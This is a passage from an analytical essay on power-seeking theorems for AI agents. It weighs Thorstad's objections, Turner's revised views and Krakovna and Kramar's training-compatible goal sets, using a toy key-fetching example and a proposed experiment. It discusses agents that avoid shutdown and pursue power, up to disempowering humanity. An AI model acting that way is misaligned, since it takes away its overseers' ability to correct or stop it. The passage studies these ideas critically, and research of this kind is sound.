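Thorstad's charge of "motivational inertness" is that rearrangements of an agent's values play no part in its decisions. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would favour survival. He compares it to a person who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values describes a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. So if 45% of goals favour fetching a key, it doesn't follow that 45% of agents will fetch it. The charge doesn't apply to the net gain under an assigned goal, which is calculated without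 any rearrangement.

His objection about premise shifting affects only the prediction. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, while the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The kiosk calculation doesn't depend on the step from one to the other. But testers can make a similar unsupported leap if they see an agent move 500 credits between two budgets and conclude that it would try to take over the company.

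Turner has come to share some of these doubts. He now considers optimal policies a misleading guide to trained agents, and thinks the theorems are more informative about goals an agent represents internally and plans towards than about the reward used to train it. The optimal value can still serve as a yardstick for an agent that isn't optimal, because it only measures what was available. But Turner's doubts do affect how to interpret under-acquisition. An agent that acts from trained habits and doesn't plan may leave a valuable resource alone without having considered it, in which case its inaction isn't restraint.

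### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to connect the theory to training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad's complaint that the theorems ignore how designers choose rewards, because the training rewards now limit the possible goals. The assumption that the goal is random may be wrong, since training may favour some compatible goals or produce an agent without a stable goal.

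The training-compatible set is also useful as a goal distribution for a yardstick. Suppose an agent trained in a version of the hall that had only the two open cells, so its training fixed their rewards and left those of the locked cells undetermined. The agent then enters the full hall with the key and already knows its goal. If the better open cell pays A, fetching the key is optimal for a share of compatible goals equal to

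1 − (A/c)².

At c = 0.95, this is 60% if the open cell gives a reward of 0.6 and 10% if it gives 0.9. An agent whose training left it well rewarded without the key has much less reason to fetch it. Researchers could test the random-draw assumption directly by training many small agents at each reward level. If about 60% of the agents trained at 0.6 and 10% of those trained at 0.9 fetched the key, the result would strongly support the assumption. If both groups fetched it equally often, the training-compatible set would be a poor guide to what these agents had learned.
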